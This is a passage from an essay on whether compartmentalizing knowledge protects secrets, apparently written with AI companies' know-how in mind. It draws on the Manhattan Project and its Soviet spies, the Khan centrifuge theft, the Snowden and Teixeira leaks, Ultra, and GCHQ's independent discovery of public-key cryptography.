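A hub is also an obvious target. Baccara and Bar-Isaac point out that if the police could see the organization's structure before choosing whom to pursue, they would concentrate on the hub. A foreign intelligence service could likewise concentrate on the 15 people. If its efforts raised each person's yearly chance of leaking to 2%, the yearly risk of total loss would be 26%.

Rønde (2001), in *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing*, studied a threat closer to the one companies face, in which rivals learn trade secrets by hiring employees. In this model, a firm can profit from restricting what employees share even when that makes the firm less efficient. The benefit is greatest when the loss of efficiency is small and competition is neither very tough nor very weak. Giving employees different pieces of information is also more profitable than giving some employees more than others.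 This favours dividing knowledge evenly among employees over creating a hub, at least where the work allows it.

### The facts that decide it

How well a company has protected its know-how depends less on the number of compartments than on whether a rival could use a single part and how many people, accounts and systems can reach several parts at once. A company could learn much of this from its own access records, although those would not show what people had told each other.

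The nature of the work limits how far a company can divide knowledge. In the five-part example, each person needs only one part. If each job required three of the five, 180 people would have to know each part, and the chance of a given part leaking within a year would be 30%. Compartments would then reduce the risk to the company's most valuable part by only a third, while still requiring all the paperwork.

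A company's need for compartments also depends on its other protections. *Knowledge protection in firms* proposes that companies restrict internal communication less when they trust their employees and have invested in patents and nondisclosure agreements, and its interviews at Hewlett-Packard supported the point about trust. *Trade Secret Protection and the Integration of Information Within Firms* (Andreicovici, Bormann and Hombach, 2025) similarly argues that stronger trade-secret laws encourage firms to share more information internally, because leaks then do them less harm. A company that mainly fears domestic competitors can rely partly on the courts, as Bimbo did to protect its muffin secrets, but courts offer little help against a foreign intelligence service.

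Dividing knowledge also protects less when it starts late. Baccara and Bar-Isaac note that a growing organization can end up with a worse structure than it would have chosen from the start, because it cannot take back earlier disclosures. Anthropic's rule about compute multipliers could protect those its researchers discovered after the rule began, but it could do much less for any that most of the staff already knew.

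## Did compartments keep the atomic bomb secret?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-known attempt to divide a large technical secret among the people working on it. Most of Congress and the public did not learn what the project was for until the United States bombed Hiroshima, and investigators found no German or Japanese spies inside it. But the Soviet Union had at least six sources in the American programme and its British and Canadian partners.

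### Groves's rules

American physicists began withholding papers on uranium fission in 1940, and the civilian committees that first ran the research required it to be divided into compartments. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took charge in September 1942, extended this to almost everything the project did. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history from the National Counterintelligence Center, says his rules gave people access only to what they needed to know and required staff to work in small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work.

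The Army divided objects as well as knowledge. It broke up the blueprints of its plants so that no single recipient could tell what a plant was for. Suppliers could not make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several firms. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, officials told workers in one plant a plausible but false story about what they were making.

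Written agreements governed what one laboratory could tell another. In June 1943 Groves set the terms for exchanges between Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on reactors and plutonium. The two could share only information that would help both. The agreement listed the permitted topics, named the people who could discuss them, and barred discussion of production reactors, weapons and schedules. For the most sensitive questions, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

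Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The Army wanted to keep Germany from learning of the bomb and speeding up its own work, and it wanted the bomb's use to come as a surprise. Groves also wanted to keep the secret from the Soviet Union, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* (2013).

But Groves also believed that compartments made the project more efficient by "making our people stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves regarded the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many components. On that view, a physicist who took an interest in another team's problem was neglecting his own. The physicists Leo Szilard and Edward Condon thought the rules held the work back.

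Groves put speed ahead of secrecy when the two conflicted. Oppenheimer had friends and relatives who were or had been Communists, and in June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the party. Groves ordered his clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later acknowledged that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer.

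### The colloquium at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer controlled security inside the laboratory's technical area, where his rules were much looser than Groves's. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* reports that written material was open to anyone whose work it would help. Oppenheimer did not restrict conversation, although he urged people to think before they spoke.

In May 1943 the laboratory also began a regular colloquium where scientists discussed each other's problems. The physicist Hans Bethe had suggested it, according to Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*. Groves objected that it was a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that it would raise morale, and that people who understood the project would better understand why it had to be secret.

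They compromised by letting scientists attend but not technicians, and Groves banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, though Los Alamos needed both. Ben Diven, a physicist at Los Alamos, remembered the meetings as freer. In the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, he recalled that hundreds of people could attend and that Oppenheimer insisted everything could be discussed. Anyone who went every week would have gained a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's work.

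For its scientists, Los Alamos was thus nearly one large compartment. Military police guarded the gates, censors read the mail, and until late 1944 residents could leave the area only in emergencies. Inside, scientists carelessly left documents unsecured, and night patrols confiscated about thirty a week. Despite these measures, Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?*, the security forces caught no spies at Los Alamos during the war.

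### Six Soviet sources

These are the six best-known sources. Three others worked mainly at Los Alamos or ended up there with Fuchs, and most of the six saw more than one site.

| Source | Where they worked | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, physicist | Birmingham, New York, Los Alamos | Research on uranium enrichment, then detailed information on bomb design |
| Theodore Hall, physicist | Los Alamos | Information on bomb design that confirmed and added to Fuchs's |
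| David Greenglass, Army machinist | Briefly Oak Ridge, then Los Alamos | Rough sketches of parts from his workshop, and names of scientists |
| Oscar Seborer, Army engineer | Oak Ridge, Los Alamos | Probably information on the bomb, but the details remain unclear |
| George Koval, Army radiation-safety officer | Oak Ridge, then Dayton, Ohio | Information on the production of nuclear materials |
| Alan Nunn May, physicist | Cambridge and Montreal, with visits to Chicago | Reports on the research, and small samples of uranium |

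Fuchs did the most damage, and stricter compartments would probably have reduced it without preventing it. He was a German refugee who joined the British bomb project in 1941 and came to the United States with a team of British scientists. In New York he worked on the theory of an enrichment plant. In August 1944 he moved to the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where he did calculations for the design of the plutonium bomb. Keeping him out of the colloquium would have meant he learned less about other people's work, but his own job required him to learn much of what he gave away. A ban on moving between sensitive compartments would have limited him to either enrichment or design.

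Better vetting might have kept Fuchs out of the project, since he had been an active Communist as a student in Germany. Once he was inside, his behaviour didn't reveal that he was a spy. In his 1950 confession, he described keeping "two separate compartments" in his mind, one for friendship and one for stopping himself when he came close to exposure.

Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he decided to help the Soviet Union. He worked on experiments related to the same bomb. An experimenter may not need to know the whole design, so tighter rules might have limited Hall's reports more than Fuchs's. But Fuchs would still have supplied the design. Soviet intelligence also used compartments, and they protected Hall. Neither man knew that the other was spying, and they used different couriers. When Fuchs's courier, Harry Gold, confessed, his testimony was therefore useless against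 Hall, whom the US government never charged.

Greenglass is the best evidence that the rules at Los Alamos did some good. As a machinist he could not attend the colloquium, and he knew mainly what passed through his workshop and what he picked up in conversation. His sketches were crude. But he lacked a physicist's training, so he might not have reported much more even if he had heard every talk.

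Too little is known about Seborer's case to draw a conclusion from it. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified him only in 2019. The evidence in the Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) includes an associate's remark to an informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". The remark doesn't make clear what he handed over, and Klehr and Haynes were still waiting for the government to declassify files about his work.

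Soviet military intelligence had trained Koval before the US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge. He checked radiation levels there, which took him into many buildings whose workers could not visit each other. He later did similar work at Dayton, where the project made another of the bomb's materials. The Army could have assigned a different safety officer to each building, but that would have taken more trained people.

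The rules limited what Nunn May learned, but he still saw enough to be useful to the Soviets. He worked at the joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal and visited Chicago several times in 1944. Groves refused another visit in 1945 because he thought Nunn May was learning too much about later developments, although he did not suspect him of spying. Investigators learned of Nunn May's spying only when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected that September.

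Security officers had more success elsewhere. From early 1943 they found employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley passing information to Soviet officials, and in 1944 they uncovered a similar operation in Chicago. The laboratories dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts. One man dismissed from Chicago had taken highly classified material with him, and officers later recovered it from his baggage in northern Canada. Investigators found about a hundred instances of possible espionage across the project.

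The leaks all went to Moscow, so Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, could combine reports from several sites and compare sources. Soviet leaders worried that their enemies were feeding them false reports, so Hall's information was valuable partly because it confirmed what Fuchs had sent.

American compartments also could not protect what the United States had shared with Britain. In the summer of 1941 a British government committee called MAUD concluded that a bomb was feasible and might take only two or three years. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, passed a copy of its report to Moscow that October, nearly a year before Groves took charge of the American project. According to an account published by the Nuclear Museum, Britain remained Moscow's main source on the bomb for a couple of years, while Soviet agents failed to contact any of the American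 scientists Moscow had first named as targets.

### Germany and Japan

Groves's rules had a better record against the enemies they were first meant for. In early 1944 the project's leaders reported that they had discovered no espionage by Germany or its allies, although there had been "suspicious indications". After Germany's defeat, the British interned ten leading German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. Wellerstein recounts that they seemed genuinely surprised by the news of Hiroshima, and some suspected propaganda. He had seen little evidence of what Japan knew, beyond accounts suggesting that some Japanese scientists were suspicious.

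The most valuable information the Germans lacked was arguably one short fact, that British and American scientists believed a bomb could be ready in time for the war. The historian David Holloway points out in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* that the MAUD report's conclusions reached the United States and the Soviet Union but never Germany. In 1942 Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what he needed for a bomb. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer thought the scientists were not serious. The German project probably never employed more than about 1,000 people. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), the Germans were "little nearer" to a bomb at the end of the war than at its beginning.

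Groves feared that German leaders might try harder to build a bomb if they learned how much the United States was spending on its own. Secrecy may have prevented this, but that is little evidence that compartments in particular helped. If Germany had no spies inside the project, separating the project's teams from one another made no difference to what Germany learned. Censorship, guarded sites and the halt in scientific publication were probably more important.

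The halt in publication gave outsiders a clue that compartments inside the project could not hide. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American articles on fission had suddenly stopped and worked out that the United States was probably building a bomb. A group of physicists in India reached the same conclusion.

### Congress and the press

Groves applied need-to-know to elected politicians as well. At first Congress had no need to know, because the project's money came out of general Army funds. By early 1944 its leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues briefed three House leaders that February and Senate leaders in June. Both groups agreed to help pass the funding without telling other members what it was for.

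Most members accepted this, but Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, had heard rumours of waste. In February 1945 he asked to inspect the sites before approving more money. Stimson and another congressman promised him a visit if he did not object in public, and he agreed. In May he and four colleagues toured Oak Ridge for two days and were convinced that the project had spent its money well.

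Secrecy helped those running the project, which had cost about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, describes the secrecy as "a blessing in disguise" because it allowed decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". Groves could gamble on unproven processes without having to defend them in Congress. The rules that protected the bomb therefore also shielded the project from people who might have found real waste.

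Keeping the project out of the newspapers was harder. In June 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or related subjects. Later that year a *Washington Post* columnist wrote that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington state. Around the same time, Tennessee newspapers quoted an official who said the Oak Ridge site was making "a weapon that possibly might be the one to end the war". Censors had both stories withdrawn before they spread far.

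According to Wellerstein, it was an "open secret" among Washington politicians and journalists shortly before Hiroshima that the Army was working on a new weapon involving atomic energy. Most ordinary Americans did not know, including many of the project's own workers, who learned from the radio what they had been making. The compartment rules worked well on people who had no agents inside the project and mostly accepted wartime secrecy.

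### How much time did the spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, a leading history of the Soviet bomb project, draws on interviews and newly available Soviet documents. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of the book, reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. By that estimate, espionage saved between about sixteen months and a little over three years.

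The estimate is no larger because Soviet physicists were already good enough to do the work themselves. Before Germany invaded in June 1941, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that a bomb would need only a modest amount of material. They worked from a paper that the physicist Rudolf Peierls had published openly and had himself used to reach a similar conclusion in Britain. Soviet scientists later developed thermonuclear weapons independently, which is further evidence of their ability.

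The intelligence still saved Soviet scientists a lot of work. Kurchatov wrote that it let them "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem. The bomb they tested in 1949 followed the American design that Fuchs had described, even though they could have produced their own design.

The Soviet government was slow to use the intelligence it received. When the MAUD report arrived in October 1941, the German army was advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that might be ready in three years was not a priority. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, also suspected that the reports were a trap to make the Soviet Union waste money. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942. As late as May 1945, the project's leaders were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority only after Hiroshima.

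Soviet secrecy also wasted some of the advantage gained from spying. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he suggested promising lines of research as if they were his own ideas, and the physicists then investigated them for themselves. This protected the spies and guarded against false information, but it took time.

Wellerstein, replying to a reader of his 2013 essay, guessed instead that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb at around the same time without any spies, because getting one depends mostly on resources and the main obstacle was a shortage of good uranium ore. Holloway's own account gives this some support. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get the uranium it needed. A reactor like the one the Americans built in Chicago in 1942 would have needed far more uranium than the Soviet Union could then get, a problem The New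 York Review of Books also describes.

The Soviets found some of that uranium in defeated Germany, where Khariton and a colleague discovered about 100 tons of uranium oxide in 1945. Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany became known in 1946. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

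A bomb requires both a design and nuclear material, so whichever takes longer determines when it is ready. Suppose the Soviet Union would have had the material in 1949 in any case. The stolen design then saved two years if Soviet physicists would have needed until 1951 to produce their own, and no time if they would have had one by 1949. But Fuchs, Koval and Nunn May also reported on how to produce the material, so a shortage of ore does not prove that espionage saved no time.

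Holloway's range is more reliable because it comes from years of research in Soviet sources, while Wellerstein offered his view as a guess. The uranium shortage is a reason to lean towards the lower end of that range. Perfect secrecy could have delayed the Soviet bomb beyond 1949 by about three years at most. That delay would have been valuable, but far shorter than many Americans expected when they thought the country could keep the bomb secret.

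### The Smyth Report

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb worked. Groves had prepared for this by asking the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write an official history. The government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), the Smyth Report described how the laboratories and production sites had developed and explained the basic physics of fission and chain reactions. It left out the practical details of designing and building a weapon.

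Smyth argued in his preface for publishing the report because citizens would have to decide what to do about nuclear weapons and could not do so wisely without information. Groves also had a security reason. Thousands of scientists could now expect questions from reporters and colleagues, and the report set limits on what they could say in reply. Groves warned in his foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission could face severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

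Groves's advisers had to decide which facts to make public. One of their tests was whether about fifteen competent scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover a fact within a year. If so, secrecy would gain little, because a rival could soon find it independently. The test was sensible, but it relied on the advisers' guess about how quickly others could work.

War Department officials maintained that the report revealed nothing important, but some scientists close to the project thought it revealed a great deal. Even without construction details, it showed other countries which broad approaches the Americans had tried and which had succeeded. A Russian translation appeared in 1946, so Soviet physicists who had never seen Kurchatov's secret intelligence reports could read about those approaches in a published book.

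## What do other secret programmes show about leaks and independent discovery?

Much of what the most damaging atomic spies gave away was information they needed for their own jobs. Other programmes have lost secrets to a translator, computer support staff and their own managers. Some information has stayed secret for decades, and at least one secret lost most of its value even though nobody leaked it.

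### A translator at a centrifuge contractor

In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with a new doctorate from a Belgian university, started work at FDO, a Dutch engineering firm. FDO was a subcontractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German venture that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas so fast that the lighter atoms, which reactors and bombs need, separate from the heavier ones. Within a week, according to a timeline from the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Khan visited Urenco's advanced plant at Almelo. He had no official clearance, but his employers consented, and he went back many times.

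*Part 1* (2021), which summarizes a British government file on the affair, reports that Khan also spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that Urenco meant to produce at Almelo. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped with the work. He spent several days in an area known as the "brain box", and someone saw him in the production area with a writing pad.

The file contains two accounts of his clearance. In one, it covered only "restricted" papers, and he received secret ones through a misunderstanding. In the other, he was cleared for secret work, but a security officer never told the three-nation commission that had to approve any outsider on the project, and had to retire over it. In both accounts, the failure occurred between the subcontractor and the consortium. The three governments had agreed on who could see the designs, but the agreement depended on someone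 at the subcontractor asking for approval.

A second boundary might have limited the damage, because Khan did not need access to the whole plant to translate a set of papers. Kernenergie in Nederland (2005) quotes a secret official report which concluded that he had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge FDO possessed.

The consequences took years to become clear. According to the Carnegie timeline, Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he arrived because he asked about technical matters outside his own projects, whereas the British file gives no grounds for suspicion before 1975. That year FDO took him off centrifuge work. It later emerged that he had asked staff to photograph drawings and that staff had been offered trips to Pakistan. He went to Pakistan before the end of the year and kept soliciting information from people at Urenco and its contractors. The Pakistani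 newspaper Dawn reported that Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said decades later that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that it could follow him. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain of the breach, according to Hansard (1980). A Dutch court convicted and sentenced Khan in his absence in 1983, but the verdict was overturned on appeal. By then the loss could not be undone, and the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* traces the technology to Iran and apparently to Libya and North Korea.

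### Support staff with the keys

Edward Snowden worked for contractors of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, for much of that time as a system administrator. He was able to copy a vast number of files himself, many of them about programmes in which he had no part, before meeting journalists in Hong Kong in 2013. US officials later estimated that he had copied about 1.5 million files, a figure Snowden disputed.

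The NSA had compartments, but system administrators had to repair servers and move files in all of them. The agency had not properly separated permission to maintain a system from permission to read what was on it. After the leak, it announced that it would cut the number of system administrators by 90% and require two people for certain transfers. The separate encryption keys in RAND's level 4 address the same weakness by letting administrators handle files they cannot open.

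Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. He needed a top-secret clearance because the networks carried top-secret material. The network checked his clearance but not his need to know, so he could search for and read reports on the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with his work. From 2022 he typed up such reports, and later photographed them, for friends on the chat service Discord. The government noticed only in April 2023, when the pictures had spread well beyond the group. Air Force investigators found that supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence and taking notes, and had told him to stop without properly reporting it.

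Both men exposed what the US government was doing and what it knew, but they took little that would help a rival build anything. Their leaks became known because the material reached an audience. Khan, by contrast, took know-how and had strong reasons to keep that secret.

### Managers who defected

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, and soon afterwards greatly expanded its secret programme to make them. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian enterprise. Compartments and cover stories kept many of its employees from learning what their research was for.

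Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, removed much of the doubt when he defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second-ranking official, reached the United States in 1992 and described most of the programme.

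The boundary that failed here was the state's control over who could leave, not an internal one as at FDO. Pasechnik and Alibek knew a great deal because they were managers, and a programme with tens of thousands of staff needs managers. Dividing the work among institutes gave no protection against the people who coordinated those institutes.

Soviet secrecy still served its purpose well, keeping the scale of the programme from foreign governments for about sixteen years. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, cite a defector's figure of "hundreds of tons" of anthrax bacteria produced after the treaty.

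### Ultra

During the Second World War, codebreakers at Bletchley Park deciphered enemy messages, including German ones encrypted on the Enigma machine. The British called the resulting intelligence Ultra. By 1945 about 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park and its outstations, and most knew little about the work outside their own section. Special liaison officers passed the intelligence to a short list of commanders, who were not supposed to act on it unless the Germans could believe it had come from another source. For instance, if a message revealed a convoy, the British might send an aircraft for the convoy's crew to see before they attacked. The German navy suspected more than once that someone was reading its signals, investigated, and decided that Enigma was safe.

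The staff then kept quiet for almost three decades. A few accounts appeared abroad, but most of the British public first heard of Ultra in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, who had organized the liaison officers, published a book about it.

Moscow had known about Bletchley's codebreaking since the middle of the war. John Cairncross, who had already given the Soviet Union the MAUD report, worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943 in a section that translated decrypts and prepared them for use. He carried some out to his Soviet contact, including material on German forces before the battle of Kursk. He could hardly have done his job without reading the decrypts, so need-to-know rules did not stop him. What failed was the search at the gate or the vetting that had let him in. Britain was already passing some of the same intelligence to Stalin's government with its origin disguised, but Cairncross supplied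 the original decrypts.

Ultra stayed secret from Germany but not from the Soviet Union. Germany didn't find out partly because the Soviet Union was at war with it and had no reason to share what it knew.

### The secrets nobody counts

Ultra is a useful check on Grimes's estimated leak rates. At his lowest rate, about 4 leaks per million people per year, 10,000 people would have had a 31% chance of keeping the secret for the 29 years from 1945 to 1974. At his highest rate, 245 per million, the first leak would have come after about five months on average. The Bletchley staff were evidently far more discreet than the higher rate implies, though deaths and the small amount each of them knew also helped keep the secret.

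A sample of leaks misses cases like this, which become public late, usually with the owner's permission, or never. But a secret may also seem to have held only because the thief said nothing. Oscar Seborer's spying at Los Alamos did not become public until 2019, so a count of known leaks in 2018 would have missed it. Nobody knows which error is larger, so estimates of the percentage of secrets that eventually leak are not very reliable.

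Some secrets that held were as small as a single number. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, is a good one. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* recounts that German scientists measured carbon's absorption inaccurately and gave up on graphite. American scientists measured it correctly, built their reactors with graphite, and withheld the result from publication. Germany never learned the correct value during the war, and its research would probably have gone very differently if it had.

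### The same idea, found twice

The clearest case of outsiders rediscovering a secret without a leak involves GCHQ, the British agency that succeeded Bletchley Park. Traditionally, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was unnecessary in principle. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one private for unlocking them.

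Ellis had no practical way to do it. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in 1973, reportedly in a single evening. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the two primes, and nobody knew a quick way to recover them from the product. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a related method that lets two people agree on a key over a line that others can hear. Academics soon published all three ideas, which are now known as part of public-key cryptography.

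| Idea | Found at GCHQ | Published by academics | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate public and private keys | 1970, Ellis | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 6 years |
| A working method based on prime numbers | 1973, Cocks | 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974, Williamson | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 2 years |

GCHQ acknowledged the work only in December 1997. There is no good evidence that any of it had reached the academics, so GCHQ's security rules seem to have prevented leaks for 27 years. But GCHQ was ahead of the academics by only two to six years, and its lead shrank with each idea, probably because outsiders were working on the same problem by the mid-1970s. GCHQ also gained little from being first, because it considered the methods impractical for the computers of the day.

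Researchers in busy fields often make the same discovery at nearly the same time, and the two AI companies that announced cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 had also found them separately. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* gives several older examples. In March and April 1939, groups in New York, Paris and the Soviet Union each measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. Their figures ranged from two to four, but all implied that a chain reaction was possible. Between the spring of 1939 and the end of 1940, France, Germany, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan began looking into military uses of uranium. A 1946 American report on wartime research found that enemy scientists often "independently discovered techniques zealously guarded by us".

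These examples have their own selection problem, because people remember coincidences and don't remark on a discovery that nobody else makes for ten years. The neutron measurements also had a common starting point, since German chemists had published the discovery of fission only months before. According to the chapter, others would probably have found fission within a few months if the Germans had kept it secret, because groups in Paris and Berkeley had come very close. That is plausible, but it is a guess about what would have happened.

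### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California started a test of independent discovery called the Nth Country Experiment, named after the worry that another, unknown country would be next to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected what the government has released about the experiment.

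Livermore assigned two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a "credible" weapon design. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use only unclassified literature, computing and technical help, and had to avoid all contact with classified information. Their supervisors dealt with them only in writing, because a raised eyebrow in conversation could have revealed that they were on the right track. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three years part-time, or about three person-years in total. Livermore concluded that they had succeeded.

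The result shows that keeping the design secret would not, by itself, reliably stop a determined government for long. It is weaker evidence that the task was easy. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, suggested that they could not. Livermore chose its staff strictly, and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could draw on two decades of open research that the scientists at Los Alamos had lacked. They produced only a paper design and did not have to obtain the nuclear material, which remains the greatest obstacle.

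### Centrifuges without Khan

The centrifuge was once a Soviet secret as well. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war held in the Soviet Union, helped solve one of its hardest problems by introducing a reliable bearing. Soviet officials released him in 1956, and US intelligence agents intercepted him that summer, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. He later rebuilt the machine in Virginia, and he didn't need Soviet documents to do it because he had worked on the problem himself.

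US officials soon worried that centrifuge technology would spread to more countries. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that West Germany then had the world's most extensive centrifuge programme and had not classified it. In 1960, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff recommended classifying the technology. One US estimate was that a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and outside help to build a centrifuge plant.

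Technology controls then became a central part of the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that they no longer prevent it, because nearly every state could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Kemp, an engineering professor at MIT and former State Department adviser, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports the finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had been real but disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing became capable of meeting the machine's requirements.

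If Kemp is right, Pakistan could probably have developed centrifuges without Khan's theft, but it would have taken longer. The argument has limits. Countries that started after 1960 already knew that centrifuges worked, and some of the early research had been public. A history of programmes that obtained centrifuges is also better evidence of whether controls can stop a country than of how long they delay it. Kemp does not propose scrapping controls, and considers them useful against more advanced centrifuges and other routes to the bomb.

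### Drawings are not enough

A long-standing objection to fears of both theft and rediscovery is that written know-how is only part of what a builder needs. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case for this in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argue that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, so a country without experienced designers has to relearn much of the craft even if it has the plans.

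MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence begins at Los Alamos. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and much of the difficulty had been in practical engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of as many as a million lines, but insisted that they still needed judgement, which they had acquired by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* puts the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen.

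For anyone trying to keep a secret, the most relevant history is how long it took other countries to copy the bomb. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's detailed description of the American bomb but still took four years to build its first, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, had to explain why he wanted so many, and eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his team "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested bomb design from China and still needed several years to make it work.

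Besides drawings, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. After the war they wrote down what they remembered in a manual, hoping it would spare Britain most of the American effort. It didn't, because each of them had seen only part of the work, and knowing what the finished weapon looked like did not tell them how to make it. An early plan called for fewer than 400 people in Britain's whole atomic research establishment, but by 1952 more than 1,000 were working on the weapon alone. The project took five years and ended with a different design from the one it had set out to copy. This suggests that a large project divides tacit knowledge among its staff even without rules requiring it, and that hiring twenty of them may not be enough to reassemble it.

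MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged limits to their evidence. Every programme they studied, except the second laboratory in the United States, had to produce nuclear material as well as a design, so the length of a programme does not show how hard the design was. Some of the designers they interviewed may have stressed judgement because they opposed a ban on testing. Their findings also did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device quickly.

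Comparing copies with the original can also mislead, because a copy that took just as long may still have saved its makers years. Holloway estimated that without its spies the Soviet Union would have needed until 1951 or 1952 to build a bomb. If he was right, espionage cut the time from August 1945 by between a quarter and nearly a half. Kurchatov's remark that intelligence let his scientists skip laborious phases fits this estimate better than Khariton's does, although the two men may have been thinking of different stages. A team can learn from stolen plans which approach works and still need years to carry it out.

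Biological weapons fit the tacit-knowledge argument even better, because living organisms behave less predictably than metal. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, examined the American and Soviet programmes and smaller ones, including those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. In each, success depended on how the programme organized its work, on its managers and on whether people could learn from one another, as well as on information and expertise. Aum spent about six years and $10 million on biological weapons and failed.

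Secrecy was one of the obstacles. A group that must hide its work has to restrict what its members tell each other, so it makes poorer use of whatever it has stolen. Eden and colleagues relate that secrecy and rigid planning in the Soviet programme encouraged staff to follow correct procedures and sometimes to fake results. But the tonnage of anthrax shows that a rich state can overcome such problems. Eden and colleagues also ask whether the argument will still hold with newer gene-editing tools, which may replace some of the skill that earlier programmes lacked.

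### What the recipient already has

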